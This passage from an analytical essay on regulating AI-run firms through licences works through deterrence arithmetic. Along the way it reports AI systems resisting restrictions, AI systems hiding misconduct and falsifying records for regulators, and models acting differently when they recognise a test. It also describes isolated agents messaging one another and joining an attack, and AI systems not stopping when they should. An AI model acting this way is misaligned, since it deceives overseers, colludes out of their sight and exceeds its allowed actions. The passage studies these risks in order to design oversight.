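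Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its older models, partly to reduce this kind of resistance. The promise may help if a model's goals extend to its stored weights. If the goals belong to one long-running task or conversation, keeping the weights would not protect them.

AI agents don't always resist restrictions. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested agents by having them check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. Anthropic's Claude Code agents stopped even when their instructions said the owner had authorized the check, because they gave the notice more authority than the instructions. But they had nothing to gain by continuing, so the test can't show what an agent would do to save a profitable business.

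### Hiding misconduct to keep a license

The more an AI's objective penalizes losing a license, the more reason the AI has to hide anything that could lead to revocation. Human-run firms such as Cruise and Arthur Andersen had the same incentive.

In a human firm, hiding misconduct usually requires several people to keep quiet, and any of them may become a witness. In an AI-run firm, one system or a group of copies could do the work, keep the records and write the reports to the regulator. Copies would not necessarily protect one another, but even separate systems can cooperate without permission. Perez reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated in the July test, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

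A regulator can test the AI system that runs a firm in thousands of invented situations, which it could never do with a human manager. These tests help only if the system behaves the same way in real business, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which models changed their behavior when they recognized a test.

If an AI-run firm with a $90 million license could gain $30 million by breaking the law, the threat of losing the license deters it only if the authority has at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the violation, proving it and revoking the license. Suppose that chance is 50 percent when the firm's records are honest but 10 percent when the AI falsifies them. With falsified records, the license deters only gains of up to $9 million. Doubling the license's value would raise that limit to only $18 million, and would double the expected benefit of falsifying the records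 from $36 million to $72 million. *The Institutional Window* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about business contracts. When the law caps the penalty, making fault easier to prove is the only way to restore its deterrent effect.

To deter the $30 million violation, the authority would therefore need a one-in-three chance of success using only evidence that the firm can't alter, such as bank records, customers' complaints and logs from computing suppliers. It would also have to avoid punishing honest firms by mistake. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested penalties on AI merchants that could make false claims about their products. A penalty that grew with each complaint above a normal level limited the harm even when merchants tried to exploit its tolerance for a few complaints. A penalty that applied only when complaints crossed a threshold allowed about twice as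 much harm, because merchants could profit between penalties. Even the growing penalty would fail if complaints about dishonest merchants were no more common than false alarms. Revocation is an extreme threshold penalty, so an authority would probably need smaller penalties as well.

Detecting misconduct is also not enough if the AI can keep operating. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm, and analyzed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but didn't, the missing element was usually technical ability, not legal authority. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. An authority that revokes an AI-run firm's license should therefore not rely on the firm's AI to shut itself down. It would need banks, customers and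 computing suppliers to stop dealing with the firm.

A way back to good standing could encourage honesty, as could the lighter penalty for reported accidents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues included one in their penalties partly to give agents less reason to conceal collusion. Suppose a firm that reports its own violation gets only a two-year suspension, costing it $17.1 million, while a firm that hides one risks permanently losing its $90 million license. Hiding costs more on average than reporting only if the authority can discover and prove more than 19 percent of hidden violations without the firm's help.
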